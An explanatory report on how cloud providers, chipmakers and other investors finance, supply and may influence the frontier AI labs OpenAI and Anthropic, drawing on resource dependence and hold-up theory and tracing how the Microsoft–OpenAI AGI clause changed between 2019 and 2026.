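# How investors and compute suppliers influence frontier AI labs

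## Who pays for and supplies the frontier labs?

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known independent ones are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both depend on outside firms for money and computing power, and often the same firm provides both. Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019, and Amazon and Google have backed Anthropic since 2023. All three backers also sell the labs' models to their own customers and build AI products that compete with those models.

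OpenAI and Anthropic have both said publicly that they will not run purely for profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's for-profit company. Anthropic's charter gives it the public purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Whether the labs can keep to these aims depends partly on what their funders and suppliers want, and on how much power those companies have to get it.

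### Why the labs need so much money

A lab trains a large model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers, of which there may be hundreds of billions. Training uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the lab pays for it before the model brings in any revenue. Running the finished model also costs money, because every answer takes chip time. People in the industry call this processing capacity "compute".

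OpenAI expected to spend around $45 billion on servers in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2024, with most of it going to Microsoft. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* cites these figures from the news site The Information. Anthropic's costs are easier to follow because it filed a prospectus in October 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing. It spent about $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Its revenue in that later quarter was $11.6 billion, up from $41 million in all of 2023, and it made an operating profit. In the next quarter, it bought about $5 billion of short-term compute and had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, as Rijo (2026) reported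 in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Very few companies can supply capacity on this scale. The three largest public clouds, which rent out computers over the internet, are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. Their parent companies planned capital spending in 2026 of about $220 billion, $170 billion and $195–205 billion respectively, according to *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter Second Order. Amazon's total also covers robots and satellites, but most of it goes into AI data centres, its chief executive told investors on a call reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). For comparison, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total by June 2026.

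The labs also get chips through the cloud companies. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and five large companies (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle) accounted for around half of its revenue from flagship AI chips in 2023–2025, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracking who owns AI hardware. In late October 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google each told investors that they could not add capacity as fast as customers were signing up for it.

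### Why cloud companies and chipmakers became investors

Frontier labs need money and computing capacity, and large cloud companies have both. The cloud companies' reasons for investing are less obvious, and the best evidence on them comes from an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, according to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

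The agreements required the labs to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's own cloud services. FTC staff called this "circular spending" and suggested that it may help the cloud companies limit their potential losses. The investor recovers some of its money through these sales even if the lab later fails, though it still has to build and power the servers. The cloud companies also received equity and, in some cases, a revenue share (a fixed percentage of the lab's revenue), and they could put the labs' models into their own products. The labs got compute at a discount.

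Amazon, Google and Microsoft had another motive to invest, because they design their own AI chips (Trainium, TPU and Maia) and a demanding customer like a frontier lab can shape the next design. FTC staff found joint chip-development plans in the partnerships. The Decoder reports that Google earns a better margin when Anthropic runs on TPUs than it would from renting out expensive Nvidia servers. Nvidia has an interest in keeping the labs on its own hardware, and it pledged $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, alongside $5 billion from Microsoft. Broadcom, a chip company that supplies Anthropic, has moved into lending. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes tied to Anthropic's chip costs, with interest that compounds instead of being paid in cash.

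### Shares, notes and promises to buy

Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. A share normally gives its holder a claim on profits and a vote on matters such as who sits on the board, but a company can separate the two. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out Class A stock with one vote per share and Class N stock with the same economic rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. Anthropic says Class N holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Class N shares generally become voting stock if a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

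A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms, so the lender gains if the company's value rises. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law.

The last instrument is a minimum-spend commitment, also called take-or-pay, under which a lab owes an agreed sum whether or not it uses the capacity. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined total of at least $276.2 billion on such terms. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

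### One dollar around the loop

Amazon and Anthropic are the best-documented example of how these arrangements work together. By June 2026, Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, with $8 billion in convertible notes and $10 billion in non-voting preferred stock, a type of share that usually ranks ahead of common stock for payment. These totals come from company filings summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

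Anthropic then spends the dollar on AWS, where it has committed at least $110 billion over the ten years to April 2036, and Amazon records the payment as cloud revenue. Claude runs on these rented servers, and Amazon sells access to it through Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models, so a company with an AWS account can buy Claude without a separate contract. Cloud companies and labs split the revenue from such sales differently from deal to deal and over time. The Decoder reported that Microsoft used to pass OpenAI 20% of Azure's revenue from OpenAI's models and now keeps all of it.

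When Anthropic sells new shares at a higher price, Amazon marks up the shares it already holds and reports the paper gain as income. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from an upward revaluation after a funding round, according to Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). These gains are large enough to distort Amazon's results. Its net income fell by 2.4% in the third quarter of 2026, which the company attributed mainly to the $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic it had recorded in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

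*Adding it Up*, from the research newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that by the end of September 2026 Amazon valued its position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice Anthropic's minimum commitment to AWS. It also found that Amazon valued its convertible notes at $146.2 billion, $15.7 billion more than the $130.5 billion Anthropic reported for the same notes. Some gap is normal because lenders and borrowers value a debt from different perspectives, but nobody has explained a gap this large. The valuations are estimates, and Amazon would learn the real price only by selling.

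Critics of circular deals worry that a supplier can create demand for its own products by lending customers the money to buy them. That description fitted Anthropic fairly well in the early years. Its revenue for 2023 and 2024 totaled $427 million, while Amazon and Google had announced investments of more than $10 billion, so investors' money must have paid most of the cloud bills. The description fits less well now, because Amazon's $18 billion is about an eighth of what Anthropic had raised by mid-2026 and about a sixth of what Anthropic has promised AWS. The rest of the AWS commitment has to be funded by other investors and by customers, who paid Anthropic more in the third quarter of 2026 than the AWS minimum averages in a year. Amazon also supplied only $5 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in its Series H round that spring, so it did not set the price that raised the value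 of its own stake. The arrangement still depends on growth, however, and The Decoder noted that both labs based their spending plans on revenue rising 20- to 30-fold by 2029.

Microsoft also both sells to OpenAI and owns a stake in it. It recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments, and OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. The stake cut Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and added $0.2 billion a year later. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release includes a second set of results that excludes OpenAI.

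### The main ties in late 2026

The table shows each partner's roles. Its investment figures come from the FTC, EconoTimes, Nolan and Rijo. The spending commitments come from Sean and from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which draws on a running count of signed compute contracts. OpenAI has published no prospectus, so the public record of who owns its shares is less complete than Anthropic's. A dash marks a gap in that record, and a tie may still exist.

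| Partner | Investor | Supplier | Reseller | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI: $13.75 billion by January 2025. Anthropic: $5 billion pledged in late 2025 | OpenAI: $250 billion. Anthropic: at least $44.9 billion | Both labs' models | Both labs |
| Amazon | Anthropic: $18 billion by June 2026 | Both labs: about $248 billion, at least $110 billion of it from Anthropic | Claude, through Bedrock | Both labs |
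| Google | Anthropic: about 14% of the equity, and up to $40 billion more pledged in April 2026 | Anthropic: at least $121.3 billion | Claude, through Google Cloud | Both labs |
| Oracle | – | OpenAI: about $300 billion | – | – |
| Nvidia | Anthropic: $10 billion pledged in late 2025 | Chips, largely through the clouds | – | – |
| Broadcom | Anthropic: $42 billion of notes tied to chip costs | Anthropic: chips | – | – |
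| SpaceX | – | Anthropic: capacity from its subsidiary SpaceXAI | – | Both labs, through xAI |

Other frontier developers fit the pattern only in part. SpaceX owns xAI, the lab Elon Musk founded, and the group also sells computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Google and, in China, Alibaba train frontier models and run their own clouds, so no outside supplier has comparable leverage over them. Mistral in France and Moonshot in China are independent companies, like OpenAI and Anthropic, but they buy much less compute. By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI has signed contracts for $730.4 billion of compute and Anthropic for $671.5 billion. Microsoft and Meta have the next largest totals, and all other buyers together account for about $32 billion.

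### How much each side depends on the other

Cloud companies report a backlog, which is business that customers have signed for but the company has not yet delivered. In spring 2026, the backlogs of Microsoft ($627 billion), Oracle ($553 billion), Google Cloud ($462 billion) and AWS ($364 billion) totaled about $2 trillion, according to figures from the news show Cloud Wars. The Information found that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for roughly half of that total. One reported Anthropic deal, worth $200 billion over five years, made up more than 40% of Google's backlog, although the minimum that Anthropic later disclosed for Google was well below $200 billion. By the end of September, the backlogs had grown to about $578 billion at AWS, $560.8 billion at Google Cloud and $677 billion at Microsoft.

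Backlog exaggerates how much the largest companies depend on the labs, because it adds up many years of payments. Cape Fear Advisors compared one year of each Anthropic contract with the supplier's annual revenue. A year's payments equalled 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Google's parent, Alphabet. The figure was 39% for both Broadcom and Akamai, a smaller cloud company, 63% for SpaceX, and about 23 times annual revenue for Nscale, a young data-centre firm. Losing Anthropic as a customer would hurt the big three, and it could put Nscale out of business.

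The big three's AI businesses are more exposed than the companies as a whole. About 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue depended on OpenAI, according to an analysis of its filings described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). Amazon is more exposed to the value of its Anthropic stake, which equals about a third of Amazon's 2025 revenue, than to Anthropic's yearly payments.

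The labs depend on cloud providers for customers as well as computing power. Cloud marketplaces such as Bedrock brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $7.8 billion, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's prospectus lists the companies that run these marketplaces as competitors. OpenAI's exposure is harder to judge because its headline revenue excludes sales through cloud partners, while Anthropic's includes them. *Adding It Up: The Other Side of the Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recounts how this difference confused investors. They had adjusted OpenAI's annualised revenue upward to match Anthropic's method, and a figure of about $70 billion circulated for weeks before the Financial Times reported in October that OpenAI's own figure was approaching $50 billion.

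## How can a partner influence a lab it does not control?

Legal control of a company usually means the power to choose most of its board. No supplier has that power over OpenAI or Anthropic. A partner can still get what it wants from a lab. Economists and sociologists worked out most of the reasons between the 1960s and 1990, while studying carmakers, newspapers and defence contractors.

### Power as the reverse of dependence

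The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that power belongs to a relationship rather than to a person. One party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. That dependence grows with how much the dependent party wants what the other provides, and shrinks with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere.

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) applied this idea to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations*, and their approach became known as resource dependence theory. According to Jaquette's university lecture *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, they thought three things decide how dependent an organisation is: how important the resource is, how freely the supplier can decide who gets it, and how few alternatives there are. Every company needs electricity, for example, but the power company has little influence over its customers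 because it cannot refuse to sell. A cloud company that is short of chips has much more choice about whom to serve.

A resource that makes up a small part of an organisation's costs can still be critical if the organisation could not function without it. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008) draws two further points from the book. Giving in to a demand makes further demands more likely, because others take the first success as a sign that the next attempt will work. And people who can secure a scarce resource gain influence inside their own organisation. In a lab, these might be the executives who negotiate for compute, and they would have good reason to speak up for a supplier's interests in meetings the supplier does not attend.

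Most organisations also depend on several others at once. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) describes this as the most distinctive and most neglected part of the theory. Their demands often conflict, and meeting one limits how the organisation can respond to the others. For example, a lab that promises one cloud company the first release of its models cannot promise the same to another.

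The evidence for resource dependence theory is decent but indirect. Wry and his co-authors examined articles in 29 journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011. They found that most mentioned it only in passing, but that its predictions about mergers, alliances and boards had largely held up. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, are more cautious because many of the early tests compared whole industries instead of companies. One test appeared to show competitors sharing directors, which US law has banned since 1914, but its industry categories were so broad that they grouped paint makers with drug companies. The theory is therefore more useful for finding where a lab is exposed than for establishing what a particular partner did.

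### The cost of leaving

A company that has plenty of alternatives before it signs a contract may have very few afterwards. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printing press whose owner installs it for a publisher. The publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, just enough to cover the owner's costs, and the next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can find an excuse to cut the payment to a little over $3,500, and the owner is still better off accepting than leaving. Economists call this hold-up, and the publisher can extract at most the difference of $2,000 a day.

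The owner can also hold up the publisher. A threat to remove the press is credible even if removal would be illegal, because a newspaper that cannot print loses money before a court can act. The owner's wish to keep future business discourages such behaviour, but the publisher may still pay for a standby press that it would not otherwise need. According to Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016), the economist Oliver Williamson went further, concluding that if an investment is worth much less in any other use, a company may be willing to make it only when both sides of the deal belong to the same firm.

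Frontier labs make investments that tie them to a particular partner. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's Azure, and changes in its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later, according to the FTC. Software written for Amazon's Trainium chips has to be rewritten before it can run on other companies' chips. Cloud companies also take a risk, though perhaps a smaller one, when they build data centres for one customer. One noted internally that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its lab partner defaulted.

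### What the contract leaves open

No contract covers everything that might happen. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. They define owning something as holding the residual rights over it. If a compute contract fixes the price and the number of chips but not who gets the first working batch of a new chip model, the owner of the data centre decides.

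When one side buys the residual rights, meaning the rights to decide what the contract does not cover, the other side loses them and has less reason to invest in the relationship. Hart, in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, concludes that it is sometimes efficient for one owner to hold all these rights and sometimes better to split them. Hart and Moore (1990) developed the theory further in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*. According to VoxEU, Hart's more recent work largely leaves the theory aside, following a critique by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. That dispute is about the formal theory, however. Somebody still has to decide what the contract does not cover, and a cloud company with no votes in a lab still owns the machines the lab runs on.

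### The channels of influence

Voting rights give a partner the most direct influence, but Anthropic's cloud partners have none. A consent right is weaker. It lets an investor block only listed decisions, such as a sale of the company, but the investor can ask for something in return for agreeing. A right to be consulted or warned is weaker still. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company was entitled to advance notice of its lab partner's important decisions, and that the companies had used such rights to varying degrees.

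Information about a lab helps a partner use its other powers. One cloud company in the FTC inquiry received weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its lab partner. A partner can use such information to tell when a lab is short of money or capacity and therefore most likely to agree to a demand. The information is also useful to a cloud company that sells competing models.

In staged financing, an investor pays in instalments as the lab meets set conditions, which gives the lab a reason to do specific things by specific dates. These conditions may be unwritten. For example, FTC staff thought that a lab might have to stay with its investor's cloud to get the next investment.

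A supplier can also decide how quickly to deliver capacity and which customer gets the newest chips, often without breaking a contract. In 2024, OpenAI's leaders were complaining that Microsoft was too slow to supply servers, according to press coverage that the FTC cites.

A partner that controls distribution can affect when a model comes out. At least one agreement in the FTC inquiry effectively barred the lab from releasing a new model through its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud. A partner can also require approval of prices. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024) reports that Amazon took one to three months to review price changes by companies selling through AWS's general software marketplace, and capped their annual increases. A frontier lab probably negotiates better terms than a small software firm, but Anthropic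 also relies heavily on cloud marketplaces for sales.

The last channel requires no action by the partner. A lab's managers may guess how a supplier would react to a plan and drop it before anyone outside the company hears of it.

### A bargaining example

All the figures in this example are invented. A lab earns $1 billion a month from its computing capacity, after running costs. One supplier provides 40% of that capacity, and the rest comes from small providers with no spare capacity. Replacing the large supplier would take nine months, so a break with it would cost the lab $400 million a month, or $3.6 billion in total.

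The supplier asks the lab not to launch a competing product, a concession that would cost the lab $1 billion. The lab would give in if it were certain that the supplier would otherwise leave. It might also give in if it were much less sure, because a 28% chance of losing $3.6 billion is an expected loss of slightly more than $1 billion. The supplier may never have to make an explicit threat. The lab should also remember Nienhüser's point about further demands, since the first concession may not be the last.

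Now suppose the lab has three large suppliers. The first still provides 40%, but the other two can replace half of that immediately and the rest after three months. A break would cost $200 million a month for three months, or $600 million, so the lab would refuse the $1 billion concession even if it knew the supplier would leave. But if the other two are sold out, as the big clouds nearly were in late 2026, replacement could again take nine months and the loss would return to $3.6 billion.

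In the third version, the lab again has one large supplier, but it is also one of that supplier's main customers. The supplier earns $300 million a month from the lab and would need ten months to fill the empty servers. Leaving would cost the supplier $3 billion, and the concession is worth only $1 billion to it, so the lab can reasonably doubt the threat, although it would lose even more than the supplier if it guessed wrong. A shortage also changes this result. If other customers are waiting and the supplier can fill the servers in one month, leaving costs it only $300 million and the threat becomes believable.

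The example leaves out compensation for breach of contract, which would make leaving more expensive for the supplier. It also leaves out any shares the supplier owns in the lab, which would lose value if the supplier left. Both make an open threat less likely, but they do much less to stop a supplier from being slow or unhelpful in ways the contract allows.

### What would count as evidence

Influence leaves little trace when a lab acts on how it expects a partner to react. If a lab delays a product that would compete with its main supplier's, its managers may have feared the supplier's reaction or thought the product was not ready, and there may be no email to show which. Political scientists use the term "non-decision-making" for keeping an issue from reaching the point of decision, and Nienhüser counts it among the behaviour that resource dependence theory has to explain.

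Shared interests can also easily be mistaken for influence. A lab and its partner both earn money when a new model comes out, so both may want an early release. If the lab would have chosen the same date on its own, the partner's enthusiasm made no difference.

The strongest evidence that a partner influenced a lab is a record that the lab changed its plans after the partner stepped in. A documented demand proves that the partner tried to influence the lab, but not that it succeeded. If the lab met a contractual condition by its deadline, the partner had tied money or computing capacity to a particular action, though the lab may have intended to take that action anyway. A right that the partner has never used is only an opportunity for influence. Most contracts and conversations between partners and labs are private, so a missing record is weak evidence that no influence took place.

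Even good records may not settle whether a company exploited its leverage over a partner. In the best-known example of hold-up, General Motors depended on Fisher Body for car bodies and eventually bought the company. Economists who later studied the history disagreed about whether Fisher had ever exploited its position.

### Do large technology firms steer AI start-ups?

The economist Cecilia Rikap argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can direct start-ups they do not own, because they control the computing power and much of the knowledge the start-ups need. She thinks ownership is the wrong measure of their influence. Her 2024 report for Common Wealth, a British think tank, compares large technology firms to franchisors such as hotel chains, which may not own the hotels that carry their name but set the hotels' methods and take a share of the revenue.

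Rikap's evidence covers investment, cloud services and research. The three companies provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. Many start-ups build and sell their products on these companies' clouds, so a start-up keeps paying them for as long as it exists. Large technology firms also hire academics part-time and sit on the committees that choose papers for major conferences. Google had nine of the 39 organisers of NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, in the year she examined.

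These figures are evidence that the companies had many opportunities to steer others, but they reveal little about how often the companies did so. Rikap calls OpenAI a Microsoft "satellite". Her most specific claim is that Microsoft pushed OpenAI to stop work on more advanced models and build the application that became ChatGPT from an existing one. If internal documents or people who were there confirmed this, it would show that Microsoft changed a very important decision at OpenAI.

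Emerson's theory suggests that dependence can run in both directions. Davis and Cobb give the example of General Motors, which needed Fisher's car bodies but was also Fisher's main buyer, so each company had power over the other. Microsoft's AI business likewise relies heavily on OpenAI, which now also has large contracts with Oracle and Amazon. "Satellite" described OpenAI better in 2019, when it had one cloud provider and little revenue, than it does in 2026.

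The reply works less well for small start-ups, because losing one would do a cloud company little harm. It is also incomplete for the large labs. Jaquette explains that Emerson did not think two parties' power over each other cancels out. Microsoft and OpenAI could each do the other serious harm, which gives both a reason to make concessions and avoid a break.

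## What did Microsoft get from OpenAI, and what happened to the AGI clause?

Under a 2019 agreement, Microsoft could license OpenAI technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but AGI itself would stay with OpenAI. AGI roughly means AI able to do most of the work people are paid for. The restriction became known as the AGI clause, and the two companies rewrote the agreement around it over the next seven years. By the end of April 2026, very little in their published terms still depended on AGI.

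### A licence for everything short of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider (Microsoft, 2019). OpenAI thought that building a product to cover its computing costs would change its focus. In a post that month, it said it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies," with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to.

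The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI had used almost the same words in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. The blog enlightenedspectator quotes a passage from OpenAI's website that described AGI as "explicitly carved out" of all its commercial and intellectual property licences. The nonprofit's board had the authority to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

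The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft would lose nothing under the clause unless AGI arrived.

### What the next $12 billion bought

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in the Musk case in May 2026 that in return Microsoft received an exclusive licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, along with OpenAI's "know-how". Microsoft earned money from OpenAI's payments for Azure, a share of profits and the return on its equity, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. By June 2026, it had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had committed, according to company filings cited by 陆 (2026) in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

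The Information reported that the licence ran until 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided before then that the company had built AGI. Microsoft would then have lost access to OpenAI's future products, according to Futurism, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Microsoft would presumably have kept access to the older ones.

By the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's 2019 cloud exclusivity had loosened to a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft new computing business before going to another supplier.

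### The October 2025 settlement

In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The negotiations took most of a year, partly because the companies disagreed about the AGI clause. OpenAI executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it. Microsoft pushed to remove the clause, according to press coverage summarised by OODA Loop. The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September (Microsoft, 2025) and a full agreement on October 28.

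Microsoft received about 27% of the new company in the restructuring, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, or about ten times what it had committed. OpenAI (2025) noted that the stake would have been 32.5% without its recent funding rounds. Microsoft's share has probably fallen since, because OpenAI announced another $110 billion of fundraising in early 2026. The restructuring also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, according to GeekWire. The earlier structure had limited OpenAI's first investors to a fixed maximum profit.

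The new agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032. These rights now included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that neither company has described. OpenAI also promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI could now release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. It could also serve US national security customers through any cloud. Fortune reported that the deal lifted a 2019 restriction on OpenAI's ability to raise capital.

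The companies made separate rules for research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. Microsoft would keep its rights to these methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. The same rule covered models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. It did not cover model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code that runs finished models, so Microsoft would keep its rights to those even if the panel confirmed AGI.

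### Amazon arrives and exclusivity ends

The October agreement kept Microsoft's licence exclusive until AGI, along with Azure's right to host OpenAI's API, the service other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Four months later, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI said it planned to use two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips.

Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement the same day, February 27, 2026, that none of this changed their agreement. OpenAI (2026) explained that Azure would remain the only host for "stateless" access to its models, in which the service remembers nothing between requests. That applied even to requests that came through Amazon. It apparently left Amazon free to host services that keep track of a longer task, as AI agents need to. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal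 action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company.

The exclusivity lasted another two months. On April 27, the companies announced that Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. OpenAI (2026) added that its products will still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

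Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of its resale revenue, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft a revenue share, but the total is now capped.

The companies had announced no further changes by early December 2026. The April announcement did not mention the $250 billion Azure commitment, but it still appeared in coverage of Microsoft's results at the end of October, including 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

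The table sets out the public terms at each stage. A dash means that neither company has published one.

| Date | Microsoft's intellectual property rights | Exclusivity | Revenue share | Cloud commitments | Role of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Licence to some pre-AGI technology | Azure is OpenAI's only cloud; Microsoft is preferred seller | – | OpenAI moves to Azure | Outside the licence |
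| 2023 to October 2025 | Licence and know-how, until 2030 | Exclusive licence; cloud exclusivity later becomes a right of first refusal | Payments in both directions, plus a profit share for Microsoft | OpenAI buys Azure services | OpenAI's board can end access to future technology |
| October 28, 2025 | Models and products until 2032, including after AGI; research until AGI or 2030 | Licence and Azure API exclusive until AGI | OpenAI pays until a panel confirms AGI | A further $250 billion of Azure; right of first refusal ends | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it |
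| February 27, 2026 | No change | No change; Azure alone hosts stateless access | No change; includes deals with other clouds | No change; OpenAI may add other suppliers | No change |
| April 27, 2026 | Models and products until 2032; research – | None, but products launch first on Azure | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing | Azure remains the primary cloud | No effect on revenue share; otherwise – |

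### Who could declare AGI, and by what test

The Charter's definition of AGI is hard to apply. It does not specify how to compare a system with people, or whether a system still counts if it costs more than they do. A lot of paid work is physical, so a model that could do every office job better than the people doing it now might still not outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Deciding whether a system qualified was up to the board of a nonprofit whose company would gain commercially if the board said yes.

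The 2023 agreement added a financial test. OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Information reported this in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). It is unclear whether the test replaced the Charter's wording or supplemented it.

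Although the new test set a figure of $100 billion in profits, it was not much easier to apply. OpenAI only needed systems capable of earning that much, so someone would have to forecast the profits of a technology that had barely reached the market. Profit is also a poor measure of danger. A model that could help someone design a pathogen might earn very little and stay inside Microsoft's licence, while a very successful advertising system could count as AGI.

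The October 2025 agreement introduced an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made clear that they did not share a definition of AGI. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, as The Decoder noted, and Nadella had described claims to have reached it as "senseless benchmark hacking", according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. In February 2026 the companies said their contractual definition had not changed, but they did not publish it.

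Once the panel was in place, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. It could still choose when to raise the question, because the published terms gave the panel no role until OpenAI declared AGI.

### What the April 2026 wording ended

Under the October agreement, OpenAI would have stopped paying Microsoft a revenue share once the panel confirmed AGI. In April, the companies said the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft both took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) interpreted the quoted phrase as a reference to the clause.

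They are right about the payments and about exclusivity, which was due to end at AGI and instead ended immediately. But the part of the clause that mattered most for safety was meant to keep AGI out of Microsoft's licence. That part had ended six months earlier, in October 2025, when the licence began to cover models built after AGI as well as before.

The research rules may still apply, because neither company mentioned them in April and terms that an amendment does not change normally remain in force. If they do, Microsoft would still lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential methods and internal-only models if the panel confirmed AGI before 2030. This could matter because a lab may use its most capable model internally before selling it, or decide not to sell it at all. But the companies said they wanted to simplify their agreement, and keeping a panel of experts for this one purpose would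 be odd. They have not said whether the panel still exists or whether they ever appointed its members.

### How much the revenue share is worth

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a source who spoke to CNBC (cited in Quartz, 2026). These payments are capped at $38 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in GeekWire. At 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after earning $190 billion in revenue covered by the agreement.

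If OpenAI's revenue held steady at $50 billion a year, roughly its pace in October 2026, it would owe Microsoft $10 billion a year and reach the cap 3.8 years after that month, in the summer of 2030. That is only a few months before the payments are due to end. If revenue instead grew by half each year, OpenAI would reach the cap in about 2.6 years, around the middle of 2029. The cap therefore saves OpenAI little unless its revenue keeps growing, in which case it could save a great deal.

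GeekWire describes the cap as a limit on payments "under the new deal", which suggests that it excludes anything OpenAI paid before April 2026. If it includes earlier payments, OpenAI will reach it sooner.

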